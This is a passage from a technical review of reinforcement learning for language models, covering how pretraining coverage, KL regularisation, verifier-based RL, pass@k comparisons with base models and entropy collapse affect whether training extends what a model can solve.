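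Cross-entropy equals a constant plus the KL divergence of the model from the data, which is the average of ln(π_D(y) / π̂(y)) over the data. This average can be low even when the model almost never produces some of the responses in the data. Suppose one model gives every response in the data a twentieth of its proper probability and puts the rest on nonsense. Its KL divergence is 3.0, but drawing about twenty times as many samples compensates for this. Another model reproduces 90% of the data in the right proportions and underweights the other 10% by a factor of a billion. Its KL divergence is only 2.0, but no realistic number of samples would recover that 10%. The second model has the lower loss but is the worse starting point for any task whose answers lie in that 10%.

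A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage, because Cov_N is at most KL/(ln N − 1). But the KL divergence of whole responses generally grows with their length. At a divergence of 5, N must be ≈ 10^22 for this bound to guarantee that the model covers 90% of the data.

Models often do much better than this, and Chen and colleagues explain why with a simple example. Suppose a response makes up 0.1% of the data distribution and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the response does not appear in the training set, in which case maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of the distribution.

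The main theorem generalises this argument. If a model underweights a training example by a factor of N, its log-likelihood on that example is ln N lower than the true distribution's. A model that does this on a substantial share of the examples loses so much likelihood that chance gains on the others cannot compensate, so maximum likelihood training does not select it. The resulting bound on Cov_N shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and part of it also shrinks as 1/ln N. The bound does not explicitly include response length. For one class of models with very many features, it depends roughly on the number of tokens that are hard to predict, which may be far smaller than the length.

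The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the maximum-likelihood model. One pass of plain stochastic gradient descent can do worse, with a coverage error that grows in proportion to sequence length. Some prompts produce gradients so large that they require a small learning rate, which makes learning from the other prompts too slow. Chen and colleagues prove that normalising each gradient removes the dependence on length, and they loosely relate this method to Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

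They also trained models on a synthetic graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage could get worse. When N was large, coverage predicted best-of-N performance better than KL divergence did, and choosing the checkpoint with the lowest divergence gave a worse model for best-of-N sampling than their own selection method. Training for the lowest possible loss could therefore hurt a developer who plans to use RL, though one small task is limited evidence about large language models. The coverage profile also generally can't be measured directly, because nobody knows the true probability of a text in the data.

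These results explain how a model inherits the coverage of its training data, but they do not show that it covers good responses missing from that data, such as a new kind of proof. The proven link is between coverage and best-of-N sampling, and Chen and colleagues say the role of coverage in methods like GRPO is less well understood.

### When the environment responds

When a model writes a single answer, only the reward is unknown. In an exchange with a user or a software tool, the model's earlier actions affect what it sees later, often with some randomness, so the learner must also find out how states change.

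Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, determines how much data such problems need under a favourable assumption. The learner knows the rewards, and it can pick any state and action and sample what happens next. It samples every pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and computes the regularised optimum as if the estimates were exact, with no uncertainty bonus. With K pairs of states and actions and an effective horizon of H steps, it gets within ε of the optimum with about

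K H³ / (ε × max(ε, 1/η))

samples, apart from logarithms and an initial requirement of order KH. No algorithm can do better over most of the range of ε. As in bandits, the penalty speeds up learning only once ε is below 1/η. With η = 10 and ε = 0.01, it reduces the number of samples tenfold compared with the unregularised problem.

The factor H³ arises because a path may return to the same state about H times, and one wrong transition estimate affects the path's value on each visit. In simulations with such loops, the error for a given amount of data grew roughly as H³. When Liu unrolled the loops so that no state could recur, the error grew roughly as H². A conversation is closer to the unrolled case if the state is the whole history, because no history occurs twice. But K would then be the number of possible histories, which makes the bound useless without some way to generalise between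 them.

The bound does not depend on the reference policy, even if that policy almost never takes some action. The learner may test any action in any state, so it does not need the pretrained model to cover them. For the same reason, the result does not address exploration. Liu names the online setting, where the data depend on the learner's own policy, as the natural next case.

Online guarantees exist for methods with a bonus, including the multi-step version of KL-UCB by Zhao and colleagues. XPO's theory also covers multiple steps, but only when transitions are deterministic. For fixed datasets, the best bound Liu cites grows as H⁷.

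Filtering complete conversations by their reward targets the wrong distribution when the environment is random. Suppose one action always earns 0.6, another earns 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the reference picks them equally often. At η = 10, the regularised optimum picks the safe action 2.7 times as often as the risky one. If the learner instead keeps each conversation with probability proportional to exp(η × reward), the risky action appears 27 times as often as the safe one in the conversations it keeps, because those where the risky action happened to earn 1 are much more likely to be kept. Liu notes that learning this filtered distribution can take a number of samples exponential in ηH.

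The theorems for greedy sampling by Wu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues cover only single-step problems, and the likelihood-ratio limits they rely on weaken quickly as steps are added. If each of H steps has a reward between 0 and 1, the total reward can reach H, so the constant exp(2η) becomes exp(2ηH) even when transitions are deterministic. At η = 1 and H = 20, this is about 2 × 10^17, compared with about 7 for a single step. The constant remains exp(2η) if transitions are deterministic and known and only the final result earns a reward between 0 and 1. If the environment responds randomly, neither theorem guarantees that sampling from the current estimate is enough.

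## Whether training on sampled answers takes a model beyond its base

RLVR, in which a program checks the model's answers, usually relies on passive exploration. The trained model answers correctly on the first attempt much more often than its base model does. Researchers disagree about whether it can also solve problems that the base model would fail even with very many attempts, and so about whether passive exploration can reach behaviour that the base model hardly ever produces.

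### Groups in which every answer fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. With a success probability of 0.001 and groups of 16, only about one group in 63 contains a correct answer.

A typical run gives each problem only a few such groups. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers to each, or about 34 answers per problem over the whole run. A problem with a success probability of 0.001 therefore had about a 3% chance of getting even one correct answer in training. They then tested the models with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With all 1,024 attempts, a model would solve such a problem at least once 64% of the time. On problems this hard, most of the change between the base and trained models must come from what the model learned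 on other problems.

To avoid wasting computation on uninformative problems, the recipe in NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) filters out those on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. This does not help the model learn to solve problems it always fails. For programming tasks, the recipe also rewards the fraction of test cases a program passes, so a group with no correct program can still have unequal rewards and therefore produce a gradient.

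### Training without the penalty

With rewards of 0 and 1, the Gibbs policy changes a success probability of p into

p exp(η) / (p exp(η) + 1 − p)

This is higher than p unless p is 0 or 1. At η = 10, it raises 0.001 to 0.96. The exact optimum of the regularised objective therefore improves on the base model for every problem the base model solves sometimes but not always, however many attempts each gets. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its base, as Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, the cause must be training on finite samples, not the regularised optimum.

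Many recipes leave out the KL penalty and so do not aim for that optimum. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among them, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that keep the penalty. The Skywork-OR1 team dropped it after a test in which it held the model so close to the reference that the model's score on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The guarantees for greedy sampling and for KL-UCB's logarithmic regret depend on the penalty, so they do not cover recipes that omit it.

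NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* keeps a penalty with β = 0.0001, which corresponds to η = 10,000. The conversion is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards, but a bound with a factor of exp(η) would be useless at anything near that value. The paper also periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model. If each stage reached its exact optimum, it would multiply the policy by another factor of exp(η × reward), and m stages would end at the Gibbs policy for mη. Resetting the reference therefore gradually weakens the penalty.

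### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models by pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion with versions that other groups had trained using GRPO. They gave the base and trained models the same prompts, without worked examples.

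The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual reasoning.

A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model answers half of the problems correctly 40% of the time and the other half 0.5% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 80% and lowers the second to 0.05%. Pass@1 doubles from 20% to 40%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solves nearly everything, while the trained model solves only 70%. The trained model can still produce the rare correct answers, but only a tenth as often as before.

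Yue and colleagues argue for a stronger conclusion, that the base model limits what the trained model can do. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. In a test on only two problems, they also found that the trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more likely answers.

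Two further comparisons strengthen the case. In the paper's own GRPO run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. In contrast, a distilled model, which was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base at every k tested. The pass@k test can therefore detect when training takes a model beyond its base. It makes sense that distillation would do this, because it supplies answers that the student would not have sampled.

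Even if the base model limits what training can achieve, trained models are well below that limit. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with each, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

### Correct reasoning or lucky guesses

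Pass@k can count a lucky guess as a success. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A model's wrong answers are not uniformly distributed, but some successes at large k may still come from faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number.

Yue and colleagues manually checked the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base models produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, 5 of 6 AIME problems and 7 of 8 visual reasoning problems. The trained models did so for 23 of 25, 4 of 6 and 7 of 8. Luck therefore seems to explain few of these successes, and no more of the base models' than of the trained models'. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to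 pass a full set of tests by accident.

The check does not settle the question for all benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues cite Wen and others (2026), who found that comparisons of coverage can change when both the reasoning and the final answer must be correct.

Sampling noise is a separate source of error. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a test of 256 attempts. Two such tests of the unchanged model would give different results for that problem 46% of the time. Lists of problems that training has "gained" or "lost" therefore include many whose results changed by chance, although the totals over a large benchmark are more reliable.

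There is also no value of k that separates problems a model is unlikely to solve from problems it cannot solve. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random text would eventually contain a correct solution, and they defend k = 128 or 1,024 as practical numbers of attempts. Pass@k is best understood as a measure of which problems a model can solve within a given number of attempts. It matters most where a checker can pick out the correct answer, because a user without a checker gains little from knowing that one of 1,024 answers is right.

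### Longer training and larger models

Liu and others reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They report that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve and can keep the trained model ahead of its base as k grows. Cheng and colleagues report the largest gains where the base model initially solves little.

In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. First-attempt accuracy (k = 1) rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points in logic puzzles. But large gains at k = 1 are compatible with either side of the dispute.

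Cheng and colleagues studied two newer models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, and found that training usually raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, however, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solves, training on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. The training data contained no BoxNet problems, so the model must have applied something it learned from mathematics.

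Whether coverage rose or fell also depended on the training data and the model. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data reversed the change in coverage on CodeContests, a programming benchmark. Training on the same mathematics data moved Qwen's and Gemma's coverage on AIME 2025 in opposite directions. These results make it hard to claim that RLVR generally expands or shrinks coverage.

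To see what had changed, they used a language model to classify the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question before training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers to that question had used. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster.

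That is weak evidence for new strategies, since a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be absent from 44% of sets of 16 samples. Cheng and colleagues do not claim more. In their mathematical model, training only changes how often a policy picks each strategy from a fixed library, which is enough to produce both outcomes. Coverage with N attempts depends mainly on problems with a success probability of around 1/N. It rises if training makes the rare strategies that solve those problems more common, and falls if training suppresses those strategies.

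*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports applying RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, the largest model in this debate. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets this as a phase of expansion followed by a phase of sharpening, in which the model only becomes more consistent on problems it can already solve. Part of the early rise may come from better formatting. Yue and colleagues noticed that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers, and a model that learns to present its answers properly will pass the checker more often without reasoning any better.

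### Sharpening the base model without training

If RLVR mostly makes likely answers more likely, the same effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from a base model's distribution raised to a power α and rescaled to sum to one. Later work describes their setting as α = 4, at which an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

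Sharpening the distribution over complete answers differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each token separately. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, and after B there is only one. Sharpening the first token with α = 4 raises the probability of A to 0.84. But each complete answer starting with A has probability 0.06, while the one starting with B has probability 0.4, so sharpening complete answers with the same α raises the probability of B to 0.995. Sharpening complete answers therefore favours early tokens that lead to a few high-probability continuations.

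There are too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly redraws part of an answer and accepts or rejects the change according to its likelihood. They report first-attempt accuracy similar to an RL-trained model's, and sometimes higher. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the finding with a faster sampler, which took 0.36 minutes per prompt instead of 4.1. The gains were smaller on a model already trained with GRPO, as one would expect if GRPO had done some of the sharpening.

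*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a newer paper, reports less favourable results for the same method. Sharpening whole answers improved three base models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling, but the RL-trained models still scored about 8 to 12 points higher than the base models with sharpening. On the harder AIME problems, they scored about 5 to 14 points higher. For one model on AIME 2025, sharpening scored 13.75%, only 0.42 points above the 13.33% from taking the most likely token at each step.

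Sharpening can only help where the base model's likely answers are usually right. If a wrong answer is three times as likely as the correct one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 81 times as likely. Training with a checker can instead make the correct answer more likely, if the model samples it. This difference may be why the gap persists on hard problems. The newer result makes it doubtful that RLVR is only sharpening, but it does not show that the trained models solve anything the base models could not solve with more attempts.

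Evidence from models' internal representations also suggests that training makes only a limited change. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic reasoning by changing the model's final output distribution and leaves its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

### Starting from tasks the base model fails

The most direct test for new abilities is to train on a task where the base model never succeeds. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, came close to this with Q, a programming language for financial databases. Their starting model had been pretrained on data that included Q code, but it solved an average of 0.0% of 136 test problems over five runs.

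| Method | Valid Q code | Test cases passed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Starting model, with worked examples in the prompt | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with worked examples during training | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

Passive exploration, helped by partial rewards, did raise the model's performance above zero. A program that passed two of five tests earned 0.4, so GRPO could learn from groups in which no program was fully correct. The model could then improve in stages, first writing valid code and then passing more tests. If only complete solutions had earned rewards, most groups would have produced no gradient.

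The worked examples helped far more. The team inserted two solved problems before the target problem in half of the prompts at first, and in steadily fewer as training went on. By the end of training the model received no examples, and it received none in the test. On five puzzle tasks, the method improved on plain GRPO for both small models they tried, but with another RL algorithm it reduced accuracy on two of the five. The examples change which answers the model samples, so they are a way of exploring. But they also bring in outside information, including reasoning for the puzzles written by GPT-5.2, a stronger model. In that respect the method resembles distillation.

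The starting model scored 0.0%, but with no success in 680 attempts, its average success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The experiment measures success on single attempts, so it doesn't show how many problems the starting model would have solved with a thousand attempts at each.

Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, use a larger sampling budget. During ordinary RLVR, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but as training continued it stopped solving others, which increasingly offset these gains. Some of these gains and losses will be the sampling noise described above. Noise is harder to credit for the results of another experiment, which restricted the updates to problems with a particular success rate. Updating only on problems where none of eight sampled answers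 was correct raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while using problems with higher success rates could lower it.

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, so the signal presumably came from occasional successes when the model tried the same problems again. If so, the result suggests that passive exploration can extend what a model solves when training concentrates on problems it solves only occasionally. The result is little evidence about problems for which a correct answer has a probability of one in a million.

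### Problems with rare correct answers

Zhou traces the losses to "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. This means its chance of success on a single attempt is at least about 0.2%. When that chance is 1%, 92% of groups of eight sampled answers contain no correct answer.

Such groups do not directly reinforce the wrong answers. In Zhou's account, the damage comes from updates on easier problems, which change the same weights and make the model more confident in general. A rare correct answer can then become too unlikely to sample before training has reinforced it. The experiments are consistent with this mechanism, but they compare models only before and after training, so they do not show it happening.

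The proposed remedy, per-problem base anchoring (PBA), checks whether each problem is safe to train on. The frozen base model first answers the problem eight times. If at least one answer is correct, the problem gets the usual GRPO update. Otherwise, the update only penalises the model for moving away from the base model on that problem. If the base model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will include a correct answer only 57% of the time. PBA protected about 70% of the problems.

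Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, with three random seeds per method. These are the results on the test problems:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 ± 0.9 | 49.6 ± 0.9 | 60.8 ± 0.8 | 68.3 ± 0.7 |
| GRPO with PBA | 29.0 ± 0.8 | 58.0 ± 1.0 | 67.9 ± 0.7 | 73.0 ± 0.6 |

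Plain GRPO's pass@256 is only 0.8 points below the base model's, about as much as results vary between seeds. The drop is far larger, 39 points, on the boundary problems in a separate set of 3,000 that Zhou sorted by difficulty. PBA kept pass@256 on those problems roughly at the base model's level.

Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, but an appendix table gives only 201 for all problems together. These counts cannot both come from the same set, so the tables may use different denominators. In both tables, far fewer problems are lost under PBA.

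Single runs of simpler alternatives suggest that the anchor is only part of the explanation. Stopping GRPO after 300 of its 1,000 updates raised pass@256 from 68.4% to 70.2% at the same pass@1. Leaving the protected problems out of training gave 70.5%, compared with 73.2% for PBA. Applying the same KL penalty to all problems gave 70.3% but reduced pass@1. By contrast, Yue and colleagues had found that a much weaker penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

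PBA is not designed to explore. PBA did no better than GRPO on problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts, and Zhou expects progress on those problems to require distillation, search or other outside help.

### A price for every gain

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) proves a theorem about a model with a fixed set of strategies, where strategy j solves problem x with probability q(x, j). A policy gives each strategy a weight w(j), and its chance of solving x is the sum of w(j) × q(x, j) over all strategies. If every strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

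The weights add up to one, so an update that raises some must lower others. When a strategy loses weight, the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that only that strategy can solve.

For example, suppose 90% of problems can be solved only with algebra and the other 10% only by trial and error, and each strategy always works on its own problems. A base model that picks each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. If training makes the model pick algebra 90% of the time and trial and error 10% of the time, pass@1 rises to 82%. With four attempts per problem, the base model is already slightly ahead, at 93.8% compared with 93.4%.

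This holds only if specialisation is nearly exclusive. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something. In Liu's example, a generalist is almost as good as each of two specialists on that specialist's own problems. Moving weight from the specialists to the generalist then raises pass@1 without making any problem harder.

A loss on one problem is also not enough to make the pass@k curves cross. For a crossing, Liu needs a second assumption, that only strategies with below-average overall success can solve the hardest problems. Training then takes weight away from those strategies, and the base model has the higher pass@k at large enough k. In simulations, the curves crossed in all 400 cases where the assumption held and in none of the 400 cases where a generally successful strategy could also solve the hardest problems.

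The theorem depends most on the assumption that the weights w(j) are the same for every problem, so the policy cannot learn to use algebra on one kind of problem and trial and error on another. A model that reads the problem first could learn to do this, and in the example above it would then solve every problem at the first attempt. Liu also proves that if each problem has its own independent policy and training follows the exact gradient, no problem gets worse and the curves never cross. Real models fall between these two cases, because they adapt to the prompt but share parameters across prompts. The theorem also assumes that each strategy's success rates are fixed, so the model cannot learn to carry out a strategy more reliably.

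Liu trained no language model and tested the theory on published results, including Zhou's. These results only partly fit the theory. Plain GRPO falls below the base model between k = 64 and k = 256, as predicted, but the model trained with PBA scores above the base model at every k that Zhou measured. Liu argues that ordinary GRPO trades pass@k for pass@1 inefficiently, that PBA improves this tradeoff, and that the loss in pass@k remains but appears only beyond 256 attempts. No pass@k curve with a limited number of attempts can refute this explanation. A better test would look for a pass@1 gain without a loss on any single problem, but it would count against the theorem only if someone had first shown that the model's strategies specialise.

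## Loss of variety during training, and attempts to restore it

A learner that relies on passive exploration can only learn from answers its policy still produces. During RLVR the policy's answers often become less varied, so finding a rare correct answer takes more samples, and some behaviours become too rare to find in practice.

Researchers usually track this variety with policy entropy, averaged over the tokens the model generates. For a choice between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely, 0.35 if one has a probability of 89%, and 0.03 if one has a probability of 99.5%. A rapid fall towards zero during training is called entropy collapse.

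### How one update changes entropy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the effect of a single small update. Let p(i) be the probability of token i at one position, so that the entropy is H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i). Suppose the update raises only the score of token k, by a small amount ε. By the softmax formula, p(k) rises by ε p(k)(1 − p(k)), and every other p(i) falls by ε p(i)p(k). These changes sum to zero, so to first order the entropy changes by −Σ ln p(i) × (change in p(i)). Substituting the changes gives

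change in H ≈ −ε S(k), where S(k) = p(k) (H + ln p(k))

S(k) is positive if p(k) is above exp(−H) and negative if it is below. Raising the score of a likely token therefore lowers the entropy, and raising the score of an unlikely one increases it.

A policy gradient step changes every score at once. Suppose the model sampled token k in an answer with advantage A, which in GRPO is the answer's standardised reward. With learning rate α, the step adds αA(1 − p(k)) to the score of k and subtracts αA p(i) from every other score. Adding up the effects gives

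change in H ≈ −αA (S(k) − S̄), where S̄ = Σ p(i) S(i)

The table applies this formula to a position with three possible tokens.

| Probability of the sampled token | Change in entropy if A = 1 | Change in entropy if A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.14α | +0.14α |
| 0.2 | +0.33α | −0.33α |
| 0.1 | +0.32α | −0.32α |

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They argue that collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse, partly because the policy samples likely tokens more often. But frequency alone cannot explain the fall in entropy. In the table, rewarding whichever token the model samples lowers the entropy seven times out of ten, but the rarer increases are large enough that the average change is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the average change is always zero to first order.

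Entropy falls because rewards are correlated with token probability. On average, the change is −α times the covariance between A and S(k) − S̄. Suppose only the most likely token in the table leads to a correct answer, and let A be the reward minus its average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The entropy then falls by an average of 0.099α per sample. About 70% of this fall comes from penalising the two less likely tokens, and the rest from rewarding the most likely one. If only the least likely token leads to a correct answer, the entropy rises by an average of 0.032α per sample.

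Some loss of entropy is normal during learning, since a model that has found the right answer should become more certain of it. The loss is harmful when the model also becomes more certain of its answers to problems it has not yet solved.

A model that has lost variety regains it slowly. Suppose it chooses between two tokens and only the less likely one is correct. If that token has a probability of 0.3, entropy rises by 0.075α per sample on average. If its probability is 0.01, the rise is 83 times smaller, or about 18 times smaller with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

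The derivation treats each position separately, although an update to a real model's shared weights changes many positions at once. It still predicted the direction of change well in experiments. Entropy fell when Wang and colleagues rewarded only tokens in correct answers with a positive S(k), and rose when they rewarded only those with a negative S(k). Both effects reversed when they penalised tokens in wrong answers instead.

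### Entropy bonuses and wider clipping

The most direct remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. For long answers, as shown earlier, this has the drawback of also spreading probability over implausible tokens. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a bonus with GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. Entropy rose, then jumped suddenly after step 1,500, which they interpret as unstable training. The bonus raised pass@1 from 11.9% to 16.0% on AIME 2024 but lowered it from 10.7% to 9.3% on AIME 2025. Pass@256 rose by one problem out of 30 on AIME 2024 and did not change on AIME 2025.

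Zhang and colleagues compared a bonus with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on six mathematics benchmarks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.6% with the bonus and 32.3% with DAPO. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it was 37.5% with the bonus and 37.3% with DAPO. These small differences are consistent with *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, which cites strong results both with and without an entropy bonus.

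Another remedy changes a limit inside PPO and GRPO. These algorithms often make several updates from one batch of samples, and they stop rewarding a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, commonly 20%, since sampling. A token that started at 1% stops being rewarded once it passes 1.2%, while a token that started at 90% never reaches the limit, because that would require a probability of 108%. The limit therefore mostly blocks rewards for unlikely tokens, and those are the rewards that raise entropy.

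DAPO's clip-higher method raises the upper clipping limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, entropy after 2,000 steps was 0.34 with clip-higher and 0.03 without it. The change requires no extra computation, but it has no effect if the learner makes only one update per batch, because the probabilities have not changed since the batch was sampled.

Wang and colleagues worked in that one-update setting, so they needed a different method. They calculated S(k) for every token in the wrong answers and excluded from the update any token whose value was far from the average. This prevented the penalties that would reduce entropy most. The calculation uses quantities the model has already produced, so it adds little computation.

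For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.9% to 19.7% and pass@32 from 50.0% to 56.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. On 500 held-out problems from the training collection, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 49.7% and pass@8 from 76.8% to 80.2%. Performance thus improved on both single and repeated attempts, but 32 attempts are too few to test the base-model dispute. The team did not report how much results varied between runs, and on three other models accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points and sometimes fell. The team had removed training problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at most once in 16 attempts, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems that a model almost never solves.

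### Controlling the direction of change

Zhang and colleagues use the formula to decide how strongly to apply each update. Their algorithm, polarity-aware policy optimisation (PAPO), predicts whether each sampled token's update will raise or lower entropy. It multiplies the advantages of entropy-lowering updates by a weight w and those of entropy-raising updates by 1/w.

The weight w depends on how fast entropy is falling compared with how fast it fell during a short warm-up period. While entropy falls as fast as it did then, w is below 1, which protects variety. As the fall slows, w rises to 1 and then slightly above it, so that training can consolidate what the model has learned. If entropy gets very low, the algorithm stops reweighting.

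Zhang and colleagues found that training needed both entropy-raising and entropy-lowering updates. With only the entropy-raising updates, the policy stayed varied but its rewards improved less. With only the entropy-lowering ones, rewards improved quickly at first, but entropy collapsed and later progress suffered.

Over the same six benchmarks, PAPO averaged 33.6% with the smaller model and 39.0% with the larger one, compared with 32.3% and 37.3% for DAPO, a fairly demanding baseline because it already includes clip-higher. PAPO also reached DAPO's late-training reward with about half the training. On AIME 2024 with the smaller model, however, PAPO scored 14.6%, while a method that updates only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy scored 16.3%. The comparison measures accuracy, so it does not show whether the extra entropy helped the model solve more problems at large k.

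### Relaxing the penalty where the model is unsure

The KL penalty can itself limit exploration. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* using a small language model, an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out the steps, then used RL to teach it eight-digit addition.

Most of the new task was familiar, but the model often failed at a few "critical tokens", where it treated the number as if it were shorter. A mistake at one of these tokens almost always ruined the answer. The pretrained model was noticeably less certain there than elsewhere, so Vassoyan and colleagues multiply the penalty at each position by

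((H_max − H) / H_max)^b

where H is the pretrained model's entropy at that position, H_max is the largest possible entropy, and b controls how strongly uncertainty matters. A position where the pretrained model is completely certain keeps the full penalty. If this ratio is 0.87 and b is 10, the penalty falls to about a quarter.

The model learned eight-digit addition substantially better with the relaxed penalty than with the ordinary one. Its probability of choosing the right critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the ordinary penalty it often fell back to its initial level. The benefit held over a wide range of values of b.

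This is a gain in single-attempt accuracy on a toy problem, and Vassoyan and colleagues name the restricted setting as their main limitation. The method also does nothing where the pretrained model is confidently wrong, because the penalty there stays at full strength. Many RLVR recipes have no KL penalty to relax. Because the penalty now varies between positions, the optimum is generally not the Gibbs policy that the convergence proofs rely on.

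### More entropy is not always more useful exploration

High entropy can come from meaningless words as well as from valid alternatives, and it does not depend on which answers the learner has already tried.

Cheng and colleagues found that high entropy often occurs at useful places in an answer. Entropy was higher than average on words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its own work. They therefore strengthen learning at uncertain positions instead of rewarding uncertainty itself. In their published code, each token's advantage A becomes

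A + min(a × H, |A|/2)

where a is 0.4 for GRPO and H is the entropy at that position. With H = 1, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.4 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.6. The model thus learns more from uncertain steps in correct answers and less from those in wrong answers. The calculation treats H as a fixed number, so training has no direct incentive to increase it.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two competitions.

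| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base, 7 billion parameters | 5.2 | 66.7 | 2.2 | 50.0 |
| GRPO | 11.9 | 46.7 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
| GRPO with changed advantages | 12.6 | 56.7 | 11.8 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 14.2 | 46.7 | 7.9 | 43.3 |
| PPO with changed advantages | 16.8 | 50.0 | 11.7 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math base, 7 billion parameters | 10.7 | 70.0 | 4.4 | 50.7 |
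| GRPO | 30.9 | 83.3 | 16.3 | 57.4 |
| GRPO with changed advantages | 33.7 | 80.0 | 17.6 | 63.6 |

The change improved pass@1 in every comparison and pass@256 in all but one. The general Qwen2.5 model trained with it still solved fewer AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts than its base model, so the method recovered only part of what training had lost. For the model specialised in mathematics, plain GRPO already outperformed the base model when many attempts were allowed.

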